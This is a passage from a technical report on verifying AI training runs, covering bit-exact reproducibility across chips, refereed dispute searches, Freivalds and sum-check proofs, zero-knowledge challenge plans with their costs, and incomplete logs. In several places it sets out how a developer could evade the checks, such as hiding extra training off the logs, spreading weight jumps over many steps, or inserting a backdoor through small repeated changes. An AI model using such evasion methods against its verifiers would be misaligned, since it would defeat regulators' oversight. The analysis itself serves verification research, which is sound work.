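A single training step can still be too large for the referee to rerun. If a run of $8\times10^{24}$ operations has 100,000 steps, each step takes about 0.93 chip-days on an H100. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the referee would also have to load 5.7 TB of state.

Arun and colleagues therefore add a second search within the disputed step. A step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, whose order the model's design fixes. Each party re-runs the step and records, for every operation, its type, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. It hashes each of these records and sends the hashes to the referee, who looks for the first one on which the parties differ. Both parties open that record, and the referee compares them:

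- If the type of operation or its connections differ, the referee checks them against the agreed model.
- If an input differs, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input came from the agreed starting state, or checks it against the output of the earlier operation that produced it.
- If only the output differs, the referee recomputes the operation.

The Merkle root of all these records is also the hash of the state after the step, so a party can't give different accounts of the step in the two searches.

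According to Arun and colleagues, resolving one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can divide the largest matrix multiplications further, into pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory.

### Why honest runs differ

This search works only if honest parties get results that match bit for bit. If two honest parties round differently in the first step, all their hashes from then on will differ. The search will end at step 1, and the referee may rule against one of them because the referee's chip rounds the way the other party's does.

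*OPEN-1B* distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same bits each time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware. Standard training software offers settings for determinism, but these don't make different types of chip agree. Differences between runs have several causes:

- Order of addition: a chip divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip divide it differently, which changes the rounding.
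- Number of chips: splitting a model over four chips instead of two changes which partial sums the chips compute. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, found that this change altered 18 times as many of a model's predictions with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.
- Choice of kernel: a kernel is the program that carries out one operation on the chip. Training software often chooses between several kernels based on the size of the arrays, the hardware and quick speed tests.
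- Combined instructions: some chips compute $a\times b+c$ with one rounding, others with two. With three significant digits, $1.01\times1.01-1.02$ gives 0.0001 with one rounding. With two it gives 0, because the product 1.0201 first becomes 1.02.
- Tiny numbers: Apple's graphics chips replace numbers very close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.
- Random numbers: the same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip.

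The solution with the least overhead is for both parties to use the same type of chip in the same arrangement, because deterministic kernels are then enough. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of only 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training library. Parties with different hardware need one of the following remedies.

### Sharing rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add numbers in its own order. Both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. The chips' 64-bit results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the differences.

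Rounding fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 0.12449 and the auditor gets 0.12451, rounding to three decimal places gives 0.124 and 0.125. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too, so both get 0.124.

However, the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. For example, the trainer might get 0.12401, which rounds down to 0.124, while the auditor gets 0.12399, which rounds up to 0.124. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 0.123. The trainer therefore records "ignore" instead of a direction when a result is already very close to its rounded value.

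With this method, every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models. The main drawback is the size of the log. Even after compression, fine-tuning GPT-2 produced about 20 MB of rounding decisions for each step of 512 tokens, or 39 KB per token. At that rate, the log for ten trillion tokens would take up about 390 petabytes, and training a larger model would produce more decisions per token. The auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones.

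Arun and colleagues also object that the differences between chips are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. The method requires calculations more precise than the target format, while developers train with fewer bits to save computation.

### Fixing the order of operations

Arun and colleagues instead make every chip add terms in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so a chip can compute many entries in parallel without affecting the result, as long as it adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. This requires new kernels but no log of rounding decisions.

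The chips lose some of their parallelism, which matters most for small matrices. On an A100 chip, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.7 times as long as it did with ordinary kernels. The slowdown was 4.7 times on a T4, an older chip with less memory. These tests used 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time.

Gensyn later extended the method to a cluster of 48 chips to train *OPEN-1B*, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The new software also fixes the order in which the chips combine their results, and the data order doesn't depend on the number of chips. An auditor can replay a step on one machine by processing each chip's share in turn and adding up the results in the original order.

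The software ran 5.2 times slower than ordinary software on the full cluster, or 6.7 times slower with hashing. Gensyn also used 8-bit integers for most of the matrix multiplications, because reproducible 16-bit training would have been even slower. After 400 billion tokens, the model's loss was about 0.2 higher than an ordinary 16-bit version's. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept a 5.2-fold slowdown, which would increase the run of 93,000 chip-days to about 484,000.

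### Making the sums exact

Fixing the order of addition isn't always enough to get the same result on chips from different manufacturers, because they can round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid the problem by making sums exact, so that neither the order nor the manufacturer affects the result. Their method is for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is one of 15 simple values, such as 0.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with its neighbours.

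Every product in a sum is then a whole multiple of some small unit. The chip adds the products in a 32-bit format that holds 24 binary digits exactly. If the products are $a_kb_k$ units, and

$$\sum_k |a_kb_k|<2^{24}$$

then no partial sum can exceed 24 digits, whatever the order. If the numbers also stay within the format's range, the chip never has to round. The software estimates this sum from statistics that it collects while converting the numbers to 4 bits. It keeps the ordinary result wherever the estimate is low enough and recomputes the rest exactly. In tests on a standard text dataset, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of results.

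AMD and Nvidia chips produced the same weights and optimiser states, to the last bit, over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the larger input sizes, making the results exact added 12% to 61% to the time per step for three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Training was still faster than with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that already wants to use this format could make its run reproducible with a moderate slowdown. Nobody has yet tried the method on a full training run, and it doesn't cover runs in 8-bit or 16-bit formats.

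*Hawkeye* (2026) instead uses an ordinary processor to imitate the exact arithmetic of certain Nvidia chips. This would suit a referee that has to recompute only one operation, because the Prover wouldn't need to change its kernels. The method doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips or training on many chips.

### Accepting small differences

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) set limits on how far the results of each operation may differ between chips, instead of requiring identical bits. One set of limits comes from the largest rounding error that is theoretically possible or very likely. The other comes from differences they measured between four types of Nvidia chip, multiplied by three for safety. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

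In a dispute, the provider splits the model's operations into groups. The challenger re-runs them and picks the first group whose output exceeds the measured limits. They repeat this within the chosen group until one operation remains. If the provider's result for that operation exceeds the theoretical limit, the challenger wins. Otherwise, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured limits. The vote requires an honest majority.

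Yao and colleagues tested the method only on inference, in which a finished model answers a request. The search took 11 to 13 rounds to find the disputed operation, and required the challenger to do 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. They also simulated providers that tried to change a model's answer while staying within the limits. No attempts succeeded against the measured limits, but up to 2.4% succeeded against the theoretical limits on an 8-billion-parameter model.

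They suggest extending the method to training by first searching for the disputed step. But differences between honest runs carry over from each step to the next. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, two honest runs from the same starting point ended almost as far apart as unrelated ones. Two complete honest runs would therefore eventually differ by more than any useful limit, so the challenger would have to restart each segment from the Prover's checkpoint, as in replay within a tolerance.

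The table lists the measured overheads. Each slowdown is relative to the ordinary version of the same software or format, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Models | Hardware | Time compared with normal | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rounding decisions (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50 (23 million parameters), GPT-2 (117 million, fine-tuned) | Nvidia A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 1.2–1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | 91–96 MB per step for ResNet-50, 18–20 MB for GPT-2 |
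| Fixed order, one chip (Arun and colleagues) | DistilBERT (66 million), Llama (1 billion; 8 billion, fine-tuned) | Nvidia T4, A100 | 3.6–4.1 times, 1.7–4.7 times and 2.3 times | Checkpoints only |
| Fixed order, cluster (*OPEN-1B*) | 1.61 billion | 48 Nvidia H100s | 5.2 times, or 6.7 with hashing | About 13 TB for a checkpoint every 100 steps |
| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion), Llama (8 billion) | AMD MI350X (Nvidia GB200 in the matching test) | 1.12–1.61 times for larger inputs, 1.15–1.77 for smaller | No rounding log |
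| Limits per operation (Yao and colleagues) | Inference only: ResNet-152, BERT-large, Qwen3-8B, Stable Diffusion | Nvidia RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100, H100 | 1.003 times (Qwen3-8B) | No extra memory |

### Who does the second run

Refereed delegation guarantees a correct result only if at least one party is honest and has done the whole computation. If the parties submit different false results, the referee will reject one and accept the other. If they submit the same false result, there will be no dispute.

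A regulator that wants this guarantee has to pay for a second run or find someone willing to do one. For the example run, a second run would take another 93,000 chip-days, compared with about 2,600 for the memorisation tests and 15 replays described earlier. It would expose even a single false step but, like any full re-run, would miss the two-run trick and any training outside the logs.

The procedure suits a customer who outsources training, because the customer can give the same code and data to two companies from the start. A frontier developer has usually finished its run before anyone questions the run, and won't want to share its code and data. The companies best equipped to repeat the run are the developer's competitors. Arun and colleagues add that the parties must be unlikely to collude or to share faults, as they might if they rented from the same data centre.

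Challengers also need a reason to pay for a second run. Yao and colleagues propose rewarding successful challengers from the cheater's penalty. But a challenger that re-runs an honest computation pays for the re-run and earns nothing, so few would keep checking if cheating were rare. Yao and colleagues therefore add random audits, funded by users' fees. If a regulator repeated one training run in twenty, the repeats would cost, on average, 5% of what all training costs. Each cheater would have a 5% chance of being caught, so by the earlier deterrence formula the penalty would have to exceed 19 times the gain from cheating.

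*OPEN-1B* divides the second run among many volunteers. At the original speed per chip, a typical step would take one H100 about 22 minutes, and the 100 steps between two checkpoints about a day and a half. At least one honest volunteer has to check each step. Together the volunteers still have to repeat the whole run, which took about 1,330 chip-days. They can do this because Gensyn published all the data, which a commercial developer would rarely do.

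A regulator could also act as the second party for only part of a run. If it replayed one segment of 1,000 steps, using 930 chip-days, and got a different final hash from the developer's, the two parties could search that segment in ten rounds of halving. A referee could then confirm the error by recomputing one operation. A court or another state would no longer have to trust the regulator's replay, but the regulator would still have to pick a segment that contains an error.

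### Questioning the Prover alone

Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover re-run a chosen segment and report finer checkpoints, in rounds, until the remaining segment is small enough for the Verifier to replay. Shavit similarly suggests that the Prover recompute intermediate checkpoints in its own data centre. The Verifier and Prover would still need a neutral cluster to check the answers confidentially, but that cluster might not have to support large-scale training.

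This looks like the dispute search, but the Verifier has no honest second run to compare with. It sees a set of reported checkpoints and has no hash that tells it which interval contains the error. Suppose a segment has 1,000 steps and only one is false. If the Verifier splits it into ten parts in each round and picks one at random, it reaches the false step with probability

$$\frac1{10}\times\frac1{10}\times\frac1{10}=\frac1{1000}$$

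The Verifier would have the same chance of detection if it skipped the search and picked one of the 1,000 steps at random. More rounds or a different split wouldn't help. To reach a 90% chance, it would have to repeat the search about 2,300 times.

The Verifier saves computation by replaying one step instead of 1,000. But its chance of finding the false step falls by the same factor, because replaying the whole segment would have been certain to expose the error. The Prover also has to retrain the segment.

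The extra rounds become useful if the Verifier has a cheap test that it can apply to every piece. The table shows the chance of reaching the false step in three rounds, if the test points to the right piece with the same probability each time:

| How the Verifier picks a piece | Chance in each round | Chance of reaching the false step |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 0.1% |
| With a weak test | 50% | 12.5% |
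| With a good test | 90% | 73% |
| By comparison with an honest full run | 100% | 100% |

One such test is the size of the weight change, which should work better on shorter pieces. Suppose the Prover hid a jump a fifth as large as the total weight change over a 1,000-step segment. Comparing whole segments might not reveal the jump, but it would be much larger than an ordinary step. If the weights moved steadily in one direction, an ordinary step would cover a thousandth of the distance, and the jump would be 200 times as large as that step. If the steps pointed in random directions, an ordinary step would cover about 1/32 of the distance, and the jump would still be about six times as large.

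A Prover that expects this test will spread the jump over many steps, as in the interpolated checkpoints that Choi and colleagues tested. But this makes more steps false. If it spreads the jump over 100 of the 1,000 steps, a randomly chosen step has a 10% chance of being false, and 22 random picks have a 90% chance of including at least one false step.

Other tests that need little compute may work less well on short segments. Shavit suggests checking that the loss falls from one intermediate checkpoint to the next, but the interpolated checkpoints passed a test of the loss. The memorisation test detected them over segments of 1,000 steps. A single step has less data to sample and changes the model much less, and nobody has measured whether the test still works at that scale. Choi and colleagues leave the whole recursive procedure to future work.

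## Proving sampled steps without revealing the model

To replay a segment, the Verifier needs the weights, data and code that developers most want to keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover re-runs the computation itself and proves that the recorded result is correct. The Verifier sees neither the model nor the data, and doesn't need a cluster that could repeat the computation. But the most efficient proof methods require exact arithmetic, and AI chips round their results.

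### Checking a matrix product

Computer scientists call the random-vector test for matrix products Freivalds' check, after Rūsiņš Freivalds, who published it in the 1970s. Suppose a Prover claims that $AB=C$, with these matrices:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. The Verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$:

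| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Half of the vectors expose the error. The Verifier can catch it more often by drawing the entries of $r$ from a larger range. If the Verifier calculates modulo a prime $p$ and draws from all $p$ values, its chance of missing the error is at most $1/p$. For a typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters, the check takes about 1,600 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

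Rounding breaks the check. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and a product that is exactly right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}100&0.4\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0.8\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

With $r=(1,1)$, the first entry of $Br$ is 100.4, which the computer rounds to 100. The first entry of $A(Br)$ is then $100+0.4$, which also rounds to 100. But the first entry of $Cr$ is $100+0.8$, which rounds to 101, so the Verifier would reject an honest Prover.

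The check could instead accept small differences, as *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) does with a tolerance based on honest runs. But when *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested such a check with 20 random vectors, the check never detected a single altered entry whose error was below the threshold.

Peigné and colleagues note that Freivalds' check would work directly if developers trained with 8-bit integers and added the products as 32-bit integers, but no frontier developer trains entirely this way. Converting the floating-point numbers used in ordinary training to exact integers would make each operation in the proof take about 121 times as much computation, and the Prover would still have to prove separately that the chip had rounded correctly.

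### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check requires the Verifier to have all three matrices, while the sum-check protocol (1992) requires only one value calculated from each. *SafetyNets* (2017) was an early use of sum-check for neural networks.

The protocol turns each matrix into a formula. If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, then $\tilde A(i,k)=1+2i+k$ gives the four entries of $A$ in the first example, and $\tilde B(k,j)=5+2k+j$ gives those of $B$. The false matrix $C$ has the formula $19+24i+3j+5ij$. These formulas also give values for numbers other than 0 and 1, such as "row 3", and the Verifier uses such values as test points:

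1. The Verifier picks $i=3$ and $j=5$. The formula for $C$ gives 181. If $C$ were correct, this would equal $\tilde A(3,0)\tilde B(0,5)+\tilde A(3,1)\tilde B(1,5)=7\times10+8\times12=166$.
2. The Prover has to send a formula for the terms of this sum. The true formula is $(7+k)(10+2k)=70+24k+2k^2$, but its values at $k=0$ and $k=1$ add up to 166, so it would expose the false claim. The Prover sends $70+39k+2k^2$ instead, because those values add up to 181.
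3. The Verifier picks $k=4$. The Prover's formula gives 258, but $\tilde A(3,4)\tilde B(4,5)=11\times18=198$, so the Verifier rejects the claim.

The Prover could escape detection only if its formula matched the true one at the Verifier's choice of $k$. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of $k$, so if the Verifier picks from two billion values, the Prover has about one chance in a billion. For larger matrices, the protocol takes one round for each binary digit of $k$, so a matrix with 16,384 columns takes 14 rounds.

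At the end of sum-check, the Verifier needs one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$. The Prover can commit to the formulas in advance and prove these values without revealing the matrices, which is why many zero-knowledge systems use sum-check. But these systems calculate modulo a prime, where every result is exact, so rounding would make an honest Prover fail.

### Proofs with approximate numbers

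Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, changed the protocol so that the Verifier accepts small differences in each round. A cheating Prover could then try to make its error look slightly smaller in every round until it falls within the tolerance. The researchers proved that the Verifier's random choices make this unlikely to work if the original error is much larger than the tolerance.

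For a sum of $2^{30}$ products, Bitan and colleagues calculate that the checks must be 111 binary digits more precise than the error the Verifier wants to catch, and the Verifier would still miss that error half the time. Reducing the Prover's chance of escaping detection to one in a billion requires 227 extra digits. A 32-bit floating-point number on an AI chip has 24 binary digits of precision, so the Prover would have to repeat the calculation in a much more precise format.

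*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends the method from single sums to whole circuits of additions and multiplications, and gives a zero-knowledge version. The result is theoretical, and several obstacles remain before anyone could use it for training. The precision the proof requires grows with the number of layers in the circuit, and the messages in the zero-knowledge version grow with the size of the private input, which here would include all the weights. Training also uses exponentials and square roots, which additions and multiplications can only approximate.

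Both methods show that a result is close to the exact mathematical answer, but not which bits the chip produced. A Prover could therefore still try to steer the model with many small changes, as the attacker in the *OVIG* tests did.

### What earlier systems proved

Earlier zero-knowledge systems convert the model's numbers to whole numbers and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips carried out. ZKML and zkLLM prove inference, while Kaizen and ZKAudit prove single training steps. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to a finished model. The newest system, from October 2026, comes from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. The speeds below are those that they and Peigné and colleagues list:

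| System | What it proves | Largest model listed | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One inference | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One inference | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| ZKAudit | One training step | MobileNet v2 (images), 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11 (images), 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | OPT, 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
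| Liang and colleagues | Loss on texts chosen by the Verifier | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps of a model 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, one after another, would take 2.8 years. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a whole training run would multiply its computation by about 500,000. On that estimate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. They also objected that such proofs reveal the model's architecture.

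Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a result about the finished model instead of its training. The developer commits to the final weights, the Verifier picks texts of up to 512 tokens, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this takes 41 to 59 seconds on an Nvidia A100. The researchers got these figures by timing separate operations on synthetic numbers and adding up the results.

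Such proofs could also help to check a transcript. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests need only the losses of committed checkpoints on chosen texts, so a Verifier might run them without seeing the weights. At the speed for a model with 13 billion parameters, a single A100 would take about 15 days to prove the losses on 5 million tokens at one checkpoint, so the tests would be slow unless many chips shared the work.

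### The June 2026 design

Peigné and colleagues propose to reduce the cost by proving only randomly chosen numbers from randomly chosen steps. Their design uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program on private inputs and proves that it did so correctly. Here the program is a public proof checker, and the private inputs come from the training run. The design has six parts:

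- Private specification: a file describes one training step, including every operation, its dimensions, the number formats, the order of additions, the communication between chips and the random seeds. The Prover publishes a hash that combines this file with Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights.
- Layer roots: at every step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six tensors in each layer. These are the layer's input and output and four tensors from its attention part, which relates the tokens to one another. A hash chain links the roots of successive steps.
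- Network anchor: a tap, or a network card with signed firmware, hashes the messages between servers. A Prover therefore can't simply invent a consistent set of roots for a computation that never took place.
- First-step proof: after the Prover has published its commitments, the Verifier picks random items from the dataset. The Prover carries out one training step on them from the starting weights and proves that it followed the specification.
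- Sampled step proofs: the Verifier picks steps, tensors and entries, and the Prover proves that those entries are correct.
- Running total: each step proof also includes the number of operations so far, and the checker rejects the proof if this exceeds the limit that the Prover declared before training.

The running total is $F(t)=F(t-1)+F_{\text{step}}$, and the checker calculates $F_{\text{step}}$ from the specification. The total therefore counts declared operations. It is evidence of actual computation only if the other checks show that the chips did what the specification describes and nothing more.

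To prove what the chips computed, the checker has to reproduce their rounding. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are whole numbers that the proof system can handle exactly. It then checks every multiplication, addition and rounding. The work needed for a proof depends on the number of constraints, the small equations that the private values have to satisfy. One multiplication and addition together take about 90 constraints. Simple functions of a single 16-bit number take less work, because they have only 65,536 possible inputs and the checker can look up the answer in a table.

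### One challenge from start to finish

For example, a network might have two layers on two servers. The first server multiplies its input by a weight matrix, replaces negative results with zero, and sends the output to the second. A tap hashes this message.

1. Before training, the Verifier commits to a secret random seed. When the run is over, it signs the last entry in the Prover's hash chain and reveals the seed. A public rule turns the seed into challenges, one of which is for a single output of the first server at step 61,803.
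2. The Prover loads the weights from that step and repeats the step on its own chips. Suppose the input row is (2, −1, 3) and the weight column is (0.5, 1, 0.5).
3. The Prover gives these numbers to the proof checker, with their Merkle paths. The checker confirms that the specification matches the published hash and that the input and weights match the roots from step 61,803.
4. The checker calculates $2\times0.5-1\times1+3\times0.5=1.5$, with the chip's rounding, and checks that the committed output is also 1.5. Since 1.5 isn't negative, the value after the next operation must be the same.
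5. The checker finds the place in the network message where this value belongs and checks that the message also contains 1.5. A Merkle path connects that part of the message to the hash from the tap.
6. The virtual machine produces a proof of about 200 KB. The Verifier checks it in milliseconds on a laptop, compares the roots in it with the hash chain and the tap's records, and accepts.

If the Prover had committed to 1.6 in step 4, it couldn't have produced a valid proof. The Verifier never sees the inputs, weights or outputs, but it can infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

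The Prover needs the old weights to answer. For Llama 3.1 405B, keeping the 2-byte weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. Proving an optimiser update would require the full state, which takes seven times as much space. For steps older than the last 100, the Prover has to replay training from a checkpoint.

### The cost for a 405-billion-parameter model

A single output of a typical matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B is a sum of 16,384 products, so proving it takes about 1.5 million constraints. Peigné and colleagues would check 4,605 outputs of each matrix multiplication, which would make a change to 1% of the outputs practically impossible to miss. For attention, where each output takes more work, they would check 500. Over all 126 layers, forward and backward, the checks would take about $2.6\times10^{13}$ constraints. They assume that one chip can prove a million constraints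 a second, so 1,024 chips would need about 7 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a full-step proof would cost about $14,000.

For a run of 100,000 steps, they propose mostly smaller challenges:

| Challenge | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
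| Full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| All challenges | 10,610 | | $326,000 |

This is about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. They also estimate that 500 to 1,000 challenges at random steps would cost $7 million to $14 million if every challenge covered the full step. The cheaper plan has more challenges in total but proves only ten full steps.

A full-step proof may cost much more than $14,000, because the estimate counts only 2,048 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, the published figure for this model, would process about 156 million tokens in each of 100,000 steps. Every entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a step. Proving 4,605 complete entries for each weight matrix would take about 2,000 times as many constraints and cost roughly $30 million per step. The Verifier could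 instead pick 2,048 of the tokens at random, but it might miss an alteration that affects other tokens.

### Measurements and estimates

The Prover also has to train with bit-exact results and compute the Merkle roots as it goes. Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. They have measured only part of this overhead, and on a much smaller model:

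| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from bit-exact training | 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096, 8.2% for 8,192 | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 8 H100 chips |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Target for an optimised program; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50–150 |
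| Proving speed | 1 million constraints per second per chip | Assumption |
| Full-step proof | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Calculated from these figures |

In the test with 8 chips, each chip stored part of the model and fetched the rest when needed. Frontier developers often also split single matrix multiplications between the chips in a server. In separate tests, the fastest bit-exact way to combine those partial results cut communication speed by 64%. This could add another 6% to 10% to training time, or less if chips can compute while they communicate. The researchers propose new software to avoid this slowdown.

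Even if training is bit-exact, a proof works only if the checker follows the chip's own rules for adding and rounding. The estimate of 90 constraints assumes that the chip adds products one at a time, but *Hawkeye* found that Nvidia's matrix units add them in groups and round at unusual points. For one sum of four products, an L40S chip gives 0 and an A100 gives 0.0020. The proof system would need a separate set of constraints for each type of chip, which Peigné and colleagues list as an open problem.

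The researchers are most uncertain about the backward pass, also called backpropagation. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation through a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Their first goal is a model with a million parameters, 405,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and they say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Kaizen and *VeriLoRA* do prove backward passes, but with whole numbers. Four months later, Liang and colleagues left the backward pass out because proving it is still impractical for large models.

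The design has 13 open problems, including how to match network messages to the tensors they carry. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. The estimate of about 36 months to a working prototype depends on progress in all these areas.

### What the challenges would catch

A challenge finds a false result only if it hits an altered matrix product in an altered step. Each step has 2,646 of these products, because the model has 126 layers with 7 weight matrices each, and each matrix requires one forward and two backward products. Suppose the Prover alters one product in each of 1% of the steps. A challenge to a random product then has about one chance in 265,000 of hitting an altered one, and 10,000 such challenges have about a 4% chance of hitting at least one. The table compares the two plans for a run of 100,000 steps, assuming that a full-step proof covers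 the whole step and that at least 1% of the entries in each altered product are false.

| What the Prover altered | Proposed mix ($326,000) | 500 full steps ($7 million) | 1,000 full steps ($14 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every product in 1,000 steps | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 99.996% |
| One product in each of 1,000 steps | 17% | 99.3% | 99.996% |
| Every product in one step | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| One product in one step | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1% |

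The cheaper plan is better at finding steps that are false throughout, while the more expensive one is better at finding small changes repeated over many steps, which a Prover might use to insert a backdoor. Neither plan is likely to find a single false step.

A single false step can hide a large amount of training, as in the earlier example where the Prover replaced a checkpoint with weights from a longer, unreported run. The forward and backward passes before and after the replacement would all be correct, and only the optimiser update between them would be false. In the cheaper plan, the ten full-step proofs would have a 0.01% chance of covering that update.

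The Verifier might close this gap by checking the updates of a few random weights at every step. A jump to another run would change nearly all the weights, so checking almost any of them would expose it. At 1,500 constraints per Merkle path, checking one weight might take about 15,000 constraints, and checking ten weights at each of 100,000 steps would cost about $12 in total, as much as a single challenge. The Prover would have to answer during training, while it still had the data. It could invent a gradient to justify the jump, but Adam limits how far one step can move a weight. The Prover would therefore have to spread the change over many steps, and random challenges would be more likely to find one of them.

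An honest Prover could fail a challenge too. Chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices, and Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of this size. The Prover doesn't store the original tensors, so it has to repeat a step to answer a challenge. If it repeats the step without the error, it gets different values, which don't match the committed roots. If 1,000 of the 100,000 steps contained such an error, an honest Prover would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500 full-step challenges. Even with 120 errors, its chance would be only about 55%. The design treats a challenge that the Prover can't answer as a failure, so the Verifier would need a way to distinguish hardware errors from cheating.

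### Checks for under-declared computation

A Verifier that only wants to enforce a compute threshold may not need thousands of challenges. Peigné and colleagues describe four ways to use more computation than declared and a direct check for each:

| What the Prover hides | What reveals it | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | The committed weights have the wrong dimensions | One weight in the first-step proof |
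| More layers | The last declared layer doesn't lead to the committed result, and its gradient is wrong | One challenge |
| More data | Some steps use items that aren't in the committed dataset | 2 inputs for 10 times the data, 7 for twice, 49 for 1.1 times |
| More steps | The tap records more rounds of messages than the declared steps would cause | One count |

They estimate the total cost at $15,000 to $25,000. The numbers for hidden data follow from a simple formula. If the Prover uses $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, only a share $1/\alpha$ of the steps use committed items. The Verifier asks for the inputs of $Q$ random steps, and the Prover passes only if all of them are committed. The probability of detection is therefore

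$$1-\alpha^{-Q}$$

For $\alpha=10$ and $Q=2$, this is 99%.

The formula assumes that the undeclared data appear in the committed inputs. A Prover could instead add undeclared items to every batch and commit only the inputs of the declared ones. Every input the Verifier asked for would then be in the dataset. But the weight gradients would be wrong at every step, so one proof covering a complete gradient would probably expose the Prover.

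None of the four checks detects training outside the committed steps, such as the hidden continuation described earlier. Suppose the Prover completes the declared 100,000 steps honestly, then trains for another 900,000 steps on new data in a cluster without taps. It has used ten times the declared data, but every input the Verifier can request comes from the declared steps, so the probability of detection is zero for any $Q$. The tap's count is also correct. To detect the extra training, the Verifier would have to find the other cluster or show that the model on sale differs from the last committed checkpoint.

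## Finding computation that the logs leave out

Replays and proofs test only the records that the Prover committed to. Even a perfect proof of the declared run therefore can't reveal a second run that the Prover left out of those records, whether it used other chips or the same chips at another time.

Logs can be incomplete in three ways:

- Unlogged work: chips that the Verifier knows of did work that they never recorded.
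- Deleted entries: the chips recorded the work, but the Prover erased or withheld the records.
- Unknown chips: the work ran on hardware that the Verifier doesn't know exists.

A Prover will use whichever gap is least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of catching one that uses the least protected gap, however good the other checks are. A Prover could also split its hidden work between gaps. If the threshold is $10^{25}$ operations, it could run $6\times10^{24}$ on known chips and $6\times10^{24}$ on unknown ones, and neither part would exceed the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each part to $5\times10^{24}$, which would expose both.

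### Counters and certificates

A chip with suitable security features could sign a certificate for each job, confirming which code and data produced the result. The Prover can't alter a signed certificate, but it could throw one away. To reveal this, the chip can count the certificates it issues, in storage where the count can only rise (for example, by burning tiny fuses). The Verifier later sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with its count. If the count is 412 and the Prover has handed over 409 certificates, three are missing. The random number stops the Prover from reusing an old answer with a lower count.

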